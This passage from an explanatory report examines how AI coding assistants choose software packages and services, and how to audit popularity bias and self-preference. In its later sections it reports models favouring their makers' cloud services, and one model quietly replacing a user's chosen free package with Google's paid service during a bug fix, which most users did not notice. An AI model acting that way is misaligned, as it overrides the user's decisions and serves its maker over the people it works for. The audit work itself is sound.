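0.648² + 0.193² + 0.159² ≈ 0.48

The index is 1 when one product has the whole market and 1/k when k products have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an equivalent number of equal competitors. For Claude Code's picks, that number is 1/0.48, or about 2.1, so they were about as concentrated as a market split equally between two firms.

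The index depends heavily on where the auditor draws the category's boundary. React Context is a feature of React, which both test projects already used, so choosing it adds no package. Excluding it leaves 74 picks and raises Zustand's share to 77% and the index to 0.65. The other two options, Zustand and TanStack Query, aren't straightforward rivals either, because TanStack Query mainly handles data fetched from a server and many programs use it alongside Zustand.

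The index also doesn't show which package leads. In July, TanStack Query got 16 picks and Zustand got 14, for an index of 0.50. This was almost the same as February's index, although the leader had changed. The change in leader is weak evidence of a real shift, because Zustand still led in one of the two projects and a lead of two picks in 30 could easily be due to chance.

### What Claude Code chose in February and July

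The February study used 100 different prompt wordings. Matching them to four projects gave 270 combinations, and Ong and Vikati ran each combination three times on each of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for a total of 2,430 prompts. Amplifying's July study used the same wordings on Fable 5 and got 761 picks from 810 answers, compared with 2,073 picks from the 2,430 prompts in February.

| Category | February: most frequent pick | July: most frequent pick |
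|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 (94%) | GitHub Actions, 55 of 55 |
| Payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 (91%) | Stripe, 21 of 21 |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 64 of 71 (90%) | shadcn/ui, 11 of 21 (52%) |
| State management | Zustand, 57 of 88 (65%) | TanStack Query, 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 73 of 125 (58%) | PostgreSQL, 24 of 45 (53%) |
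| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 32 of 77 (42%) | Own code, 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Login systems | Own code, 52 of 109 (48%) | Own code, 28 of 44 (64%) |
| Feature flags | Own code, 55 of 80 (69%) | Own code, 32 of 45 (71%) |

The models had information about Redux but never picked it as their first choice. Their answers mentioned it 23 times and offered it twice as a second choice, so an audit that counted mentions would have made it seem like a package the models were likely to pick.

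The winning package was 76% stable across phrasings on average, but stability varied widely by category. All five phrasings gave the same winner in six categories, including databases and payments. In five other categories, including caching and file storage, at most two phrasings gave the same winner, so testing only one phrasing there would give an almost arbitrary answer.

Picks also varied by model. In the JavaScript project that needed a database tool, Prisma made up 79% of Sonnet 4.5's picks, while all of Opus 4.6's picks were Drizzle. A share pooled across the three models therefore doesn't describe any of them. An auditor should report the exact model and the version of the agent software, and treat the result as out of date once either changes.

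Custom code received 252 picks, more than any single product, but those picks span 12 categories, while each product competes mainly in one. Ong and Vikati reread 50 of them and found that about 80% were clearly cases of building from scratch. Ong later wrote in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that custom code was the top pick in 12 of 20 categories, but the published counts show it leading in only three: feature flags, login systems and live updates.

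By July, in-house code had risen to 163 of 761 picks, or 21.4%, and another recent model, Opus 4.8, reached 20.5% on the same prompts. The increase is probably real, although the absence of a user may partly explain why the share is so high. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable named a commercial product that could replace the code later, so some of those vendors may still make a sale.

A change of denominator can also look like a change in behaviour. Ong and Vikati first gave Sonnet 4.5's rate of in-house code as 9.5%, and Amplifying's July study gives 11% for the same runs. The first figure divides by all 810 answers, the second by the 699 with a usable pick. A February table that compares the models has a worse problem, because it appears to show the wrong measure. It lists Zustand at 96%, 96% and 100%, though Zustand's overall share was 65%. Those numbers match the proportion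 of answers with any usable pick, which was 29, 29 and 30 out of 30.

### How far agents agree

Armature's study, the largest comparison of different agents, covered 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, using 1,163 prompt variations. The three agents picked the same tool in only 42% of matched comparisons. For voice agents, for example, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Some categories still had a clear winner. According to Pinggy, Stripe got about nine in ten payment picks, while PayPal came up in 139 sessions and was never picked.

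These results come from the 5,292 sessions that Armature published, 31% of the total. Armature judged these sessions "valid and ready to be published" and may release others later, so the unpublished sessions include both faulty and valid runs. If it also published 31% of the database sessions, Neon's 66% could correspond to anything from 21% to 89% of all database sessions. The true figure is probably far from both limits, but confirming that would require a count of exclusions by category and reason.

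The validity rules can favour vendors too. For monitoring, Armature's judge rejected a session if the agent installed OpenTelemetry, a free toolkit for collecting performance data, without a platform to send the data to. A developer might consider that a legitimate choice.

Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor in about two thirds and Claude Code in roughly 30%, although Claude Code's rate rose to about 80% in newer fields such as sandboxes. Web pages change, so a repeat audit of Codex could give different picks even if the model stayed the same. The auditor should save the searches and the pages each agent opened, and give every agent the same web access. In the English–Chinese comparison, two of the agents had web tools but Kimi had none.

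Whether 42% is low depends on how many agents are compared and how much each one's picks vary between runs. In Ong and Vikati's English results, any two of the three agents gave the same top pick on 59–63% of prompts, while all three agreed on 47%, as agreement among three is bound to be lower than agreement between two. Across two runs of the same prompts, Claude's top pick stayed the same 79% of the time, Kimi's 70% and GLM's 65%. Much of the apparent disagreement between agents could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, so an audit should report agreement between agents alongside agreement between runs.

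Agreement by category is a cruder measure. Ong found that Codex and Claude Code had the same most frequent answer in seven of 12 categories, but in six of those the answer was to write custom code. The only named product they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting logs.

Studies of newer agents may need to count something other than individual packages. Amplifying (2026), published on October 6, compared how OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse handled the same request for an app. Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own platform, while Muse built local servers and tried to open them to the public. Choosing a platform settles many smaller choices, so counting each of those as a separate pick would overstate how many choices the agent made.

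### What agents add to real projects

Laboratory tests have assistants build something new, which most work on real projects doesn't involve. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined November 2025 data on 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 1,832 public repositories. The new code imported (loaded) a library in 29.5% of them, but only 345, or 1.3%, added a dependency to the project's manifest. When agents needed a library, they mostly used one that the project or the programming language already provided.

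The 1.3% may be much too low. Singla and colleagues studied the same collection of pull requests and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems instead of four languages, but this hardly explains an elevenfold difference. In TypeScript and JavaScript, Twist and Zhang found additions in only nine of 7,480 pull requests, and those nine added 95 packages. A parser that recognised newly created manifests but missed single lines added to existing ones would produce this pattern, though neither paper tests this.

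Singla and colleagues' method may instead overcount. It gives an average of 9.6 dependency changes per human pull request, which suggests that a few very large changes, or many copies of the same manifest, make up much of the total. Anyone who quotes one count should also quote the other until someone runs both parsers on the same files.

Twist and Zhang found that agents imported 3,988 distinct external libraries. They contrast this variety with the narrow preferences that earlier studies found in models outside an agent, and suggest that project context and greater autonomy broaden the choice. That may be true, but the contrast would appear even if agents had very rigid preferences. Laboratory studies repeat one task and measure how often the model picks the same package, while a field count collects names from thousands of different tasks. An agent with one fixed favourite for each of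 1,000 tasks would have a Herfindahl index of 1 on every task, but could still add 1,000 names to the field count.

Existing projects also lengthen the list. When an agent imports a package that a project adopted years ago, the import reflects the maintainers' choice, and different maintainers chose different packages. Users may also have named a package in their request, which laboratory prompts never do. Twist and Zhang found 1,119 different packages among 2,128 newly added dependencies, but they attribute much of this variety to a few pull requests that set up entire new projects.

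Some packages are also especially common in the field data. Pytest, a testing package, appears in 812 of the 1,914 Python pull requests that imported an external library (42%), and React appears in 36% of the corresponding TypeScript and JavaScript ones. These figures mix packages the agents chose with packages the projects already used. A fair comparison with the laboratory results would use only pull requests that add a package for a particular purpose to a project that had none for that purpose, and would calculate shares within that purpose. Twist and Zhang's data is too sparse for this comparison outside Python and C#. In TypeScript and JavaScript, even the packages added most often were added in only three pull requests each.

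## Testing whether picks follow popularity or fitness

Popularity bias means choosing a widely used package more often than its fitness for the task justifies. Pick share alone can't reveal it, so a test also needs a measure of fitness that doesn't depend on popularity. Even before coding assistants, software for recommending packages tended to suggest popular ones that might be irrelevant to the task. Di Sipio (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, tried language models as a remedy. Extra training and a penalty for popular packages made the suggestions more varied but did not remove the bias.

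Lulla and Zhang plan to check whether one package takes more than half of the picks, and whether the same package leads across two agents and two programming languages. Few packages exist on both PyPI and npm, so the same one can rarely lead in both languages. Lulla and Zhang rightly decided against comparing the picks with an equal split among the candidates, because that assumes every candidate suits the task equally well. The two planned checks measure concentration, so they can't show whether a package leads because it is popular or because it suits the task best.

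### Tasks with a known adequate solution

If a task comes with a working solution, an auditor can check whether the assistant adds a popular package that the solution doesn't use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with reference solutions. No task description named a package from its solution, and each model answered each task three times. The models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date, but auditors can still use the design.

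In 305 of the tasks, the reference solution did not use NumPy, a very popular package for numerical work. The models used it in 192 of these (63%). This figure appears to count every task where at least one of the eight models used NumPy, so it overstates how often a single model did. Twist and colleagues report that at most 45% of the tasks where a given model used NumPy had a reference solution without it, and a single model that used NumPy in all 192 tasks would have exceeded that limit.

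A reference solution is only one good answer, so using NumPy where that solution doesn't may do no harm. Pandas and Matplotlib, the next most common packages in the answers, both depend on NumPy, so a program that uses either one already has NumPy installed. The prompt also told the models to use an external package, although milder wordings produced similar preferences. A stricter audit would collect several good solutions for each task and count only the packages that none of them needs.

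Each model used between 32 and 39 different packages across all the tasks. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python packages had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the benchmark's reference solutions use only 34 packages in total, about as many as each model used.

The study also compares established packages with newer rivals. The models used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer package for similar work that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. That growth is a measure of popularity, so it doesn't show that Polars suited these tasks better. Star counts don't predict the picks well either. For a distributed computing project, the models used Dask in 52% of answers, although its rivals Ray and Celery both had more stars.

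### Matched pairs

Another design keeps the task fixed and changes only the package named in the prompt. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) matched 170 Python packages into 188 pairs of competitors and asked six models to complete the same tasks with each package. The models wrote 25,500 programs, and each program's score was the average of five quality measures. Another language model judged three of these, including correctness, by reading the code without running it.

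The scores differed substantially in 126 of 1,128 comparisons, or 11%. In the other 89%, the model's skill with the two packages gives little reason to prefer either. Zhang and colleagues stress that the better package depended on the model in 86% of pairs, but near ties would produce a similar result. If chance decided every comparison, all six models would agree on the winner in one pair in 32, so the winner would change in 97% of pairs.

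The study's leading example shows how hard it is to match equivalent packages. GPT-4o had to write code that read a map file and converted its coordinates. The code scored 90 with the package GDAL and 49 with Shapely. Shapely works with geometric shapes and needs other packages to read files and convert coordinates, so the two are not equivalent for this task. An auditor should have someone complete the task with each package before treating the two as a match.

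These scores measure how well a model uses a package it has been given. To test for popularity bias, the auditor also has to run the same tasks without naming a package. If a model writes equally good code with two packages but picks the more popular one in 95% of runs, popularity is a likely explanation, though an arbitrary habit could produce the same result. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found strong arbitrary habits in four recent models that chose between equivalent ways of writing code. For each of six choices, the researchers designated one option as the alternative. When the project contained no relevant example, no model ever used the alternative in five of the choices. In the sixth, the models used it in nearly every run, but never when the surrounding code used the other option. The study tested coding style rather than packages, but it suggests that auditors should not expect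 an even split between equally good packages and should keep code that already uses either one out of the test project.

### Requirements that favour the less popular package

The test is clearer when only the less popular option meets a requirement, because the auditor then knows which pick is right. Twist and colleagues ran a similar test with programming languages, asking models for the initial code of five projects that need speed or close control of the machine, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python is slower than C++ or Rust, yet it was the most frequent choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust.

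The models had used Python for 90–97% of ordinary exercises, so the demanding projects probably changed some picks. The study can't show how many, because it didn't include the same projects without the demanding requirement. Python may also be a reasonable choice for a first draft that someone will later rewrite.

An invented example shows how to add the missing comparison. Packages A and B both resize images, and A has far more users. An auditor asks an assistant 100 times to add image resizing to a project, and the assistant picks A 95 times and B 5 times. The auditor then requires the program to handle images too large to fit in memory, which only B can do. In 100 new runs, the assistant picks B 20 times.

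B could have gained at most 95 picks and gained 15, so the requirement moved about 16% of the picks that it could have moved:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16

If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points, so the requirement almost certainly had some effect. But in 80 runs the assistant still picked a package that can't do the job. The auditor should report this clear failure to serve the user alongside the 16%. The auditor should also test an irrelevant sentence of similar length, because any change to the prompt might shift some picks.

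The result doesn't show why the assistant kept choosing A. It may not have the information that B handles large images, or it may have it and still choose A by default.

### What a model advises and what it uses

Asking the assistant for advice helps show whether it lacks information about a package or fails to use that information when writing code. If the assistant in the example names B in 90 of 100 answers when asked which package handles very large images, it has the information but doesn't use it when writing code. The auditor should ask for advice in a separate session, since an assistant that has just recommended B will probably go on to use it.

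Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best packages for each of five projects, then compared each ranking with how often the model used each package in 100 attempts at the project. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Only 9 of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation, with values from 0.41 to 0.73.

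This evidence of disagreement is weaker than it looks. For the database project, every model used the package SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. That left almost nothing to rank, so the test was very unlikely to find a significant correlation even if every model had also recommended SQLAlchemy first.

A simpler comparison from the language test is more convincing. A model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. For the demanding projects, the models seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it off the list, but they still wrote the code in Python. By their own rankings, this was an inferior choice. One possible justification is that a model can be better at writing Python than at writing the language it recommends.

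### When popularity makes a package fitter

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* measured how much better models code in popular languages than in less popular ones. It gave five models 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site that checks programming solutions automatically, and asked them to solve each one in nine languages, which produced about 135,000 programs. The table shows how often the first attempt passed for two of the models and six of the languages.

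| Language | Popularity rank, June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| C | 3 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Go | 7 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| Rust | 13 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
| Racket | Unranked | 20.8% | 17.1% |

Success rates drop sharply for the two rarest languages, but among the others they follow popularity only loosely. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go than in C. The paper reports an average gap of 44.8 percentage points between DeepSeek-V3's success rates in popular and less popular languages, but the rates it lists give a gap of about 28. Even 28 points overstates the gap for Go and Rust, where the model did nearly as well as in the popular languages.

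For frameworks, which provide the basic structure of an application, the paper tested three coding assistants running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Each assistant had to build 17 ordinary applications with each of six combinations of tools. The experimenter helped only by passing error messages back to the assistant. With established combinations, such as React and Express, the assistants completed most of the applications, often within three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix, they often needed more than five attempts or never succeeded. In a second set of tasks, which were specialised, code using mainstream tools needed one or two rounds of correction, while code using niche tools often needed five to ten. The gaps may be narrower with today's agents, which are much better at fixing their own errors.

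The paper also concludes that models favour Python and JavaScript even where Go or Rust would suit the task better. Its experiments can't show this, because every prompt named the tools to use. They measure how well the models succeed with those tools, which is one part of fitness. Someone who can't program and wants a working website is better off with a framework that the assistant gets working in two attempts than with one that runs faster but takes eight attempts.

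Assistants can have other good reasons to favour popular packages. Twist and colleagues note that established, actively maintained packages often give more reliable code, and that shared defaults make programs easier to read and combine. A larger community can also help with problems. When the request contains no unusual requirement and the assistant has no time to check maintenance records, the most widely used package is a sensible guess.

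Judging fitness by popularity is still a guess, and an assistant with registry access can often check the facts directly. Popularity partly reflects past use, because tutorials and old code stay online after maintainers leave. It also reflects average demand, so it is least useful when a user needs something that most users don't. An assistant may also be better at using a popular package only because it has seen more examples of it. That is a good reason to choose the package for today's user, but it doesn't make the package itself better.

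### Newer packages and forgotten ones

Recent models don't always pick the oldest or most widely installed option. Opus 4.6 prefers Drizzle to the older Prisma, and Claude Code's picks don't include Redux. In older tests by Twist and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built a web server with FastAPI, released in 2018, in 48% of attempts and with Flask, released in 2010, in 39%. The eight models together used Flask in 88% of attempts.

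These picks are evidence against a fixed preference for incumbents, but they don't show that the models now choose by fitness. A newer package may win because it is better, or because developers were writing about it enthusiastically when the training data was collected. Repeating the NumPy test on current models would help settle this, and Twist and colleagues have published their code and tasks.

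Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) makes nearly the opposite claim, that assistants are reviving millions of abandoned packages that human developers would rarely choose. Snyk sells tools that check package health, so it profits if customers believe this. The post estimates that almost 90% of open-source packages are dormant but doesn't measure how often assistants pick them. Its only example of a real pick is gorilla/sessions, a Go package that a model recommended even though the package's maintainers had archived it. Gorilla/sessions was once well known, so the example fits a bias towards formerly popular packages better than it fits Snyk's claim.

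The field data doesn't support Snyk's claim either, at least for the most frequent additions. In the pull requests that Twist and Zhang studied, the packages that agents most often added to Python projects include requests, NumPy, pandas and pytest, all of them famous. The rarer additions could still include neglected packages. To test the claim, someone could compare the maintenance records of all 1,119 packages that the agents added with those of packages that people added to similar projects.

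### Vulnerable versions

An assistant can pick the right package but install a version with known vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose such versions 2.46% of the time and people 1.64% of the time. A patched release was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix because 37% of them required upgrading to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 13% for people.

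Agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable versions and removed 826, while human changes introduced 659 and removed 1,975. Some human changes may have been dedicated security updates. Copies of the same manifest could also distort these counts, since one vulnerable version may be counted many times.

Lock files also list transitive dependencies, so they could account for part of the elevenfold gap between the two counts of packages that agents added in these pull requests. Twist and Zhang excluded lock files, while Singla and colleagues describe reading manifests and don't mention lock files.

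Differences between file formats suggest that much of the rest comes from additions that Twist and Zhang's software missed. It found new dependencies in 6.1% of C# pull requests and 2.8% of Python ones, but in only 0.2% for Go and 0.1% for TypeScript and JavaScript. In a C# project file or Python's requirements.txt, each new line is recognisable as a dependency by itself. In Go's go.mod or npm's package.json, a new line usually sits inside a block whose heading appears further up. The software read only the added lines, so it would detect the heading only when the whole block was new. Twist and Zhang checked 100 changes per language by hand, but such a small sample could easily contain few or no missed additions. Running the software on a few hundred pull requests known to add one npm package would show how often it misses them.

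### Versions from memory and versions from the registry

Popularity is a particularly poor guide to versions, because the release people have written most about is usually an old one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each package, the typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. The lag was longest for Qwen3.5, the model with the most recent training data. The models also largely named the same old versions. The package requests, which fetches web pages, has more than 50 releases, but 75% of the answers for it gave version 2.31.0.

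Between 37% and 56% of each model's answers involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. These percentages overstate the rate in ordinary work because the study included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also include versions that no model chose, because Wang and colleagues substituted the latest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. Django 6.0.1, the vulnerable version that appears most often in the results, came out after most of the models' training data ended, so nearly all of its 400 appearances must come from this substitution.

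Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. Giving them a list of safer versions cut the share of affected answers to between 11% and 28%. The models evidently couldn't reliably tell which vulnerabilities a version had, information that a registry or vulnerability database can supply.

Agents with access to package tools do much better. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks in six package ecosystems and checked whether the version they declared allowed the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). But for each model, 30 of the outdated runs involved GitHub Actions, a service for automated testing and release that has no install command to look up the current version. In those runs, the agents wrote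 version tags from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

Neither agent declared an outdated version in any valid Python or npm run. They mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release, or wrote a version range that allowed it. In Maven, a package system for Java, Opus looked up current versions in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Their outdated rates were 20% for Opus and 63% for DeepSeek. When Sharma and colleagues added a check that rejected outdated versions and supplied the current number, the agents nearly always corrected the version. DeepSeek sometimes treated the unfamiliar numbers as a possible attack, and in one run it maintained that a real release did not exist.

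The latest version of a package isn't always the best fit for a project. Both agents sometimes deliberately chose an older release because the newer one didn't work with the project's other software, and some teams wait a few days before adopting any new release. An audit should record whether a version is outdated, whether it has a known vulnerability, and whether the project had a reason to use it. It should also record whether the agent looked up the version, because an agent that relies on memory will make more outdated picks as new releases come out.

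## Testing whether an assistant favours its maker's products

A model can use a company's product almost every time even when a different company made the model. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models for Python code that turns speech into text. DeepSeek-V2.5, which is not a Google model, used Google's speech service in 98.6% of its answers. If a Google model had used it as often, a raw count would have looked like favouritism.

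An auditor therefore needs controls, which are models whose makers have no stake in the product. To estimate own-product preference, the auditor takes the share of runs in which the maker's model picks the maker's products and subtracts the controls' mean share for those products on the same tasks. Suppose a model picks its maker's database in 60% of runs, while three controls pick it in 20%, 30% and 40%:

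60 − (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = +30 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that leads all the models to choose the product, such as its popularity or a large number of tutorials. It can't remove the effect of something that influences only the maker's model, which may not be deliberate favouritism. The auditor should calculate the gap for each task and then average the gaps, because pooling the runs first would distort the result if the models had different numbers of valid runs on each task.

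### VIBench

The main test of whether an assistant favours its maker's products is VIBench, a benchmark that Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They call this preference "vertical integration bias". VIBench has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as file storage, translation or login. Amazon, Google, Microsoft (grouped with OpenAI) and Alibaba offer a comparable service in every scenario, and IBM offers one in 16.

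Ten of the 13 models come from these companies, and the other three, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, are controls. Each scenario has four tasks, which the models attempted five times in each of three prompt formats: a plain description, partial code with gaps to fill, and a description with a list of documented alternatives. This produced 15,600 answers. A program then searched each answer for package names, web addresses and other signs of a particular company's service, and split the credit if it found more than one company. It agreed with 99.5% of 400 labels the researchers had checked by hand, but they had used the same labels to refine it, so it is probably a little less accurate on new code.

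The table gives each model's gap from the controls in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Model | Affiliated services | Single answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8* | +39.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5* | +16.3* |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2* | +30.8* |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8* | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9* | +18.2* |
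| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9* |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1* | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3* |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9* | +2.4* |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6* | Not tested |

In single answers, six of the ten affiliated models significantly favoured their makers' services and two significantly avoided them. Raw shares would have been misleading because the controls used some makers' services far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services in 23.8% of answers, less often than the controls (28.2%), whereas Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's in only 3.2%, but more often than the controls (0.2%).

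The result also depends on which companies count as affiliates. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own services 3.6 points more than the controls and Microsoft's Azure services 3.2 points less. Grouping the two companies almost cancels these gaps, so the table shows no preference. An audit should report the maker's own products and its partners' products separately.

### How much depends on the controls

The controls differed widely. Grok used Google's services in 18.9% of answers and Mistral in 33.7%. With Grok as the only control, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have appeared to favour Google's services by about 5 points instead of using them less than the control. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them with every combination of controls, by between 13 and 28 points.

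The significance tests in the table don't cover this uncertainty. They resample the prompts but keep the same three controls, so they show only that the gap from these particular models is unlikely to be due to chance. In the invented example, models with no stake evidently vary a lot. If the maker's model were a fourth model of the same kind, a gap of at least 30 points in either direction would occur about one time in eight, so three controls are too few to conclude much about a single model.

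The pattern across companies is better evidence. For each of the five groups of services, the model that used them most was one of that group's own models. If each group's heaviest user were picked at random from the 13 models, this would happen about once in 12,000 times. Agent runs show the same pattern. Some own-product preference is therefore very likely real, although its size in any one model is uncertain. For instance, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of single answers, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.0%), so a good part of Flash's 18.8-point gap may be unrelated to who made it.

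A control may not be neutral either. Its maker may have an unannounced partnership, or may have trained it on another company's model and passed on that model's preferences. Auditors should therefore publish each control's share alongside the mean.

### Agent runs and later files

Catal and colleagues also ran ten of the models as agents in OpenCode, a harness that none of the model makers owns. Each model built 200 projects of ten files each. All seven affiliated models now favoured their makers' services. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's in 71.4% of the main files, and no model from another company exceeded 41.8%.

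The larger task explains only part of the increase. Nova Pro used Amazon's services in 23% of the main files when it wrote all ten files in a single response, without an agent's tools, and in 70% when it worked as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of Google's services rose from 43% to 79% between the same two conditions, but GPT-5.4 Mini hardly changed. Something about working step by step seems to strengthen the preference in some models, but the study doesn't identify what. The harness also makes some difference. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, Flash's gap was almost the same, while Nova Pro's fell from 30.8 to 22.9 points and Qwen 3.6 Plus's disappeared.

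Four files in each project did jobs unrelated to the main task. In one run, Amazon's Nova Pro and the two controls, DeepSeek and Grok, all used Amazon services to store and search a program's logs. For translating messages, checking them for unsafe content and two other jobs, Nova Pro used Amazon services every time, while the controls used other companies' services.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in the unrelated files. Much of this would have happened with any model, since the control models stayed with Google 45% of the time in scenarios where they had also started with it, compared with 92% for Flash. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Nova Pro also stayed with their makers' services more than the controls did, by 30 to 47 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

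Catal and colleagues call this "cascade lock-in", which implies that the first choice causes the later ones. To test this, they fixed the provider in the first file for three models. The unrelated files used the same provider 78% of the time when it was the model's own maker and 50% of the time when it was a competitor. Of the files that used a different provider, 75% used the maker's services. The first choice therefore affects later ones, but the models also favour their makers' products regardless of the first choice. Staying with one company can suit a user who wants a single account and bill, so an auditor should count persistence as a fault only if it exceeds the persistence seen in the controls or conflicts with a stated need.

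### Listing the alternatives

Listing the alternatives in the prompt doesn't reliably remove the preference. In single answers, the list changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap from +30.9 points to −3.5, but Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +16.8 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from +1.0 to +9.1. In agent runs, Nova Pro's gap fell from 51 points to 11 with the list, while Flash's stayed at 39.

The order of the listed options can matter more than whether the prompt includes a list at all. Four affiliated models, running as agents, picked their makers' services 67% of the time when those services were listed first and 30% when they were listed last. Catal and colleagues rotated the order in the main experiment, and any audit that supplies options should do the same. Leaving the maker's service off the list cut its share to less than 1%, even though the prompt still allowed the model to use it. A user can therefore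 avoid a company's services fairly easily, but has to know beforehand that the assistant may favour them.

VIBench provides little evidence about how assistants choose between competing packages. Choosing Amazon's message queue does bring in boto3, Amazon's Python package, but no scenario offers a choice between two free packages for the same job. Catal and colleagues also tested no Anthropic models, although they used Claude Opus 4.6 to help draft the tasks and refine the detection software. Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in the table.

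### Services replaced without a request

A model can also replace a service that the user has already chosen. One of the researchers behind *The Invisible Hand* asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech package. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug without replacing Dragonfly.

To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues gave the seven models existing programs to debug, translate into Java, extend, test or tidy up. They found 11,582 replacements in 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the lowest (1.4%). Most replacements occurred in translation and debugging. Some of those in translation may have been unavoidable, since a Python package often has no Java version. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are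 out of date.

Google benefited most often, from 14.9% of the replacements, and Microsoft lost out most often, in 11.5%. Since about 85% of the replacements benefited someone other than Google, most of them can't be a sign of preference for it. They are better evidence that the assistants fail to follow choices users have already made. In a small experiment, 87% of participants did not directly notice the replacement and accepted the code.

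When writing new programs, the models favoured a few large providers. In the 15 scenarios that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve, five of the seven models mostly preferred Amazon. The other two, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1, preferred Google. Gemini's result is consistent with a model favouring its maker's products, but it is weak evidence on its own because Llama, which Google did not make, showed the same preference.

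Market share doesn't explain the pattern either. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market and Amazon 32%, yet the models used Microsoft's Azure in only 2% of their cloud-hosting programs and Amazon in more than 30%. However, revenue is an imperfect guide to what models learn from, because a provider that mainly serves large companies may earn a lot while appearing in relatively little public code.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent replacements by changing the prompt. They used a subset of prompts that included many known to cause replacements, so the starting rate was high, at about 30%. Telling the model to use the service already in the code cut the rate to 10%. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised it to 44%, with increases in all seven models, perhaps because the request prompted the model to reconsider the user's choice. Auditors should therefore test such remedies before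 recommending them.

### Developer tools that AI companies own

Both studies mostly concern cloud services. Since December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have been buying companies that make tools for writing, installing and running code, so their assistants now regularly have to choose between a tool their maker owns and its rivals.

Anthropic bought Bun on December 2, 2025 (Willison 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). Bun runs JavaScript programs and installs packages, and it competes with Node.js and npm. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the permissive MIT licence and to make it the tool "of choice" for JavaScript developers. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, said the same team will keep working in public. He compared the relationship to the one between Google's Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, but "with more independence" for Bun's team to serve other users.

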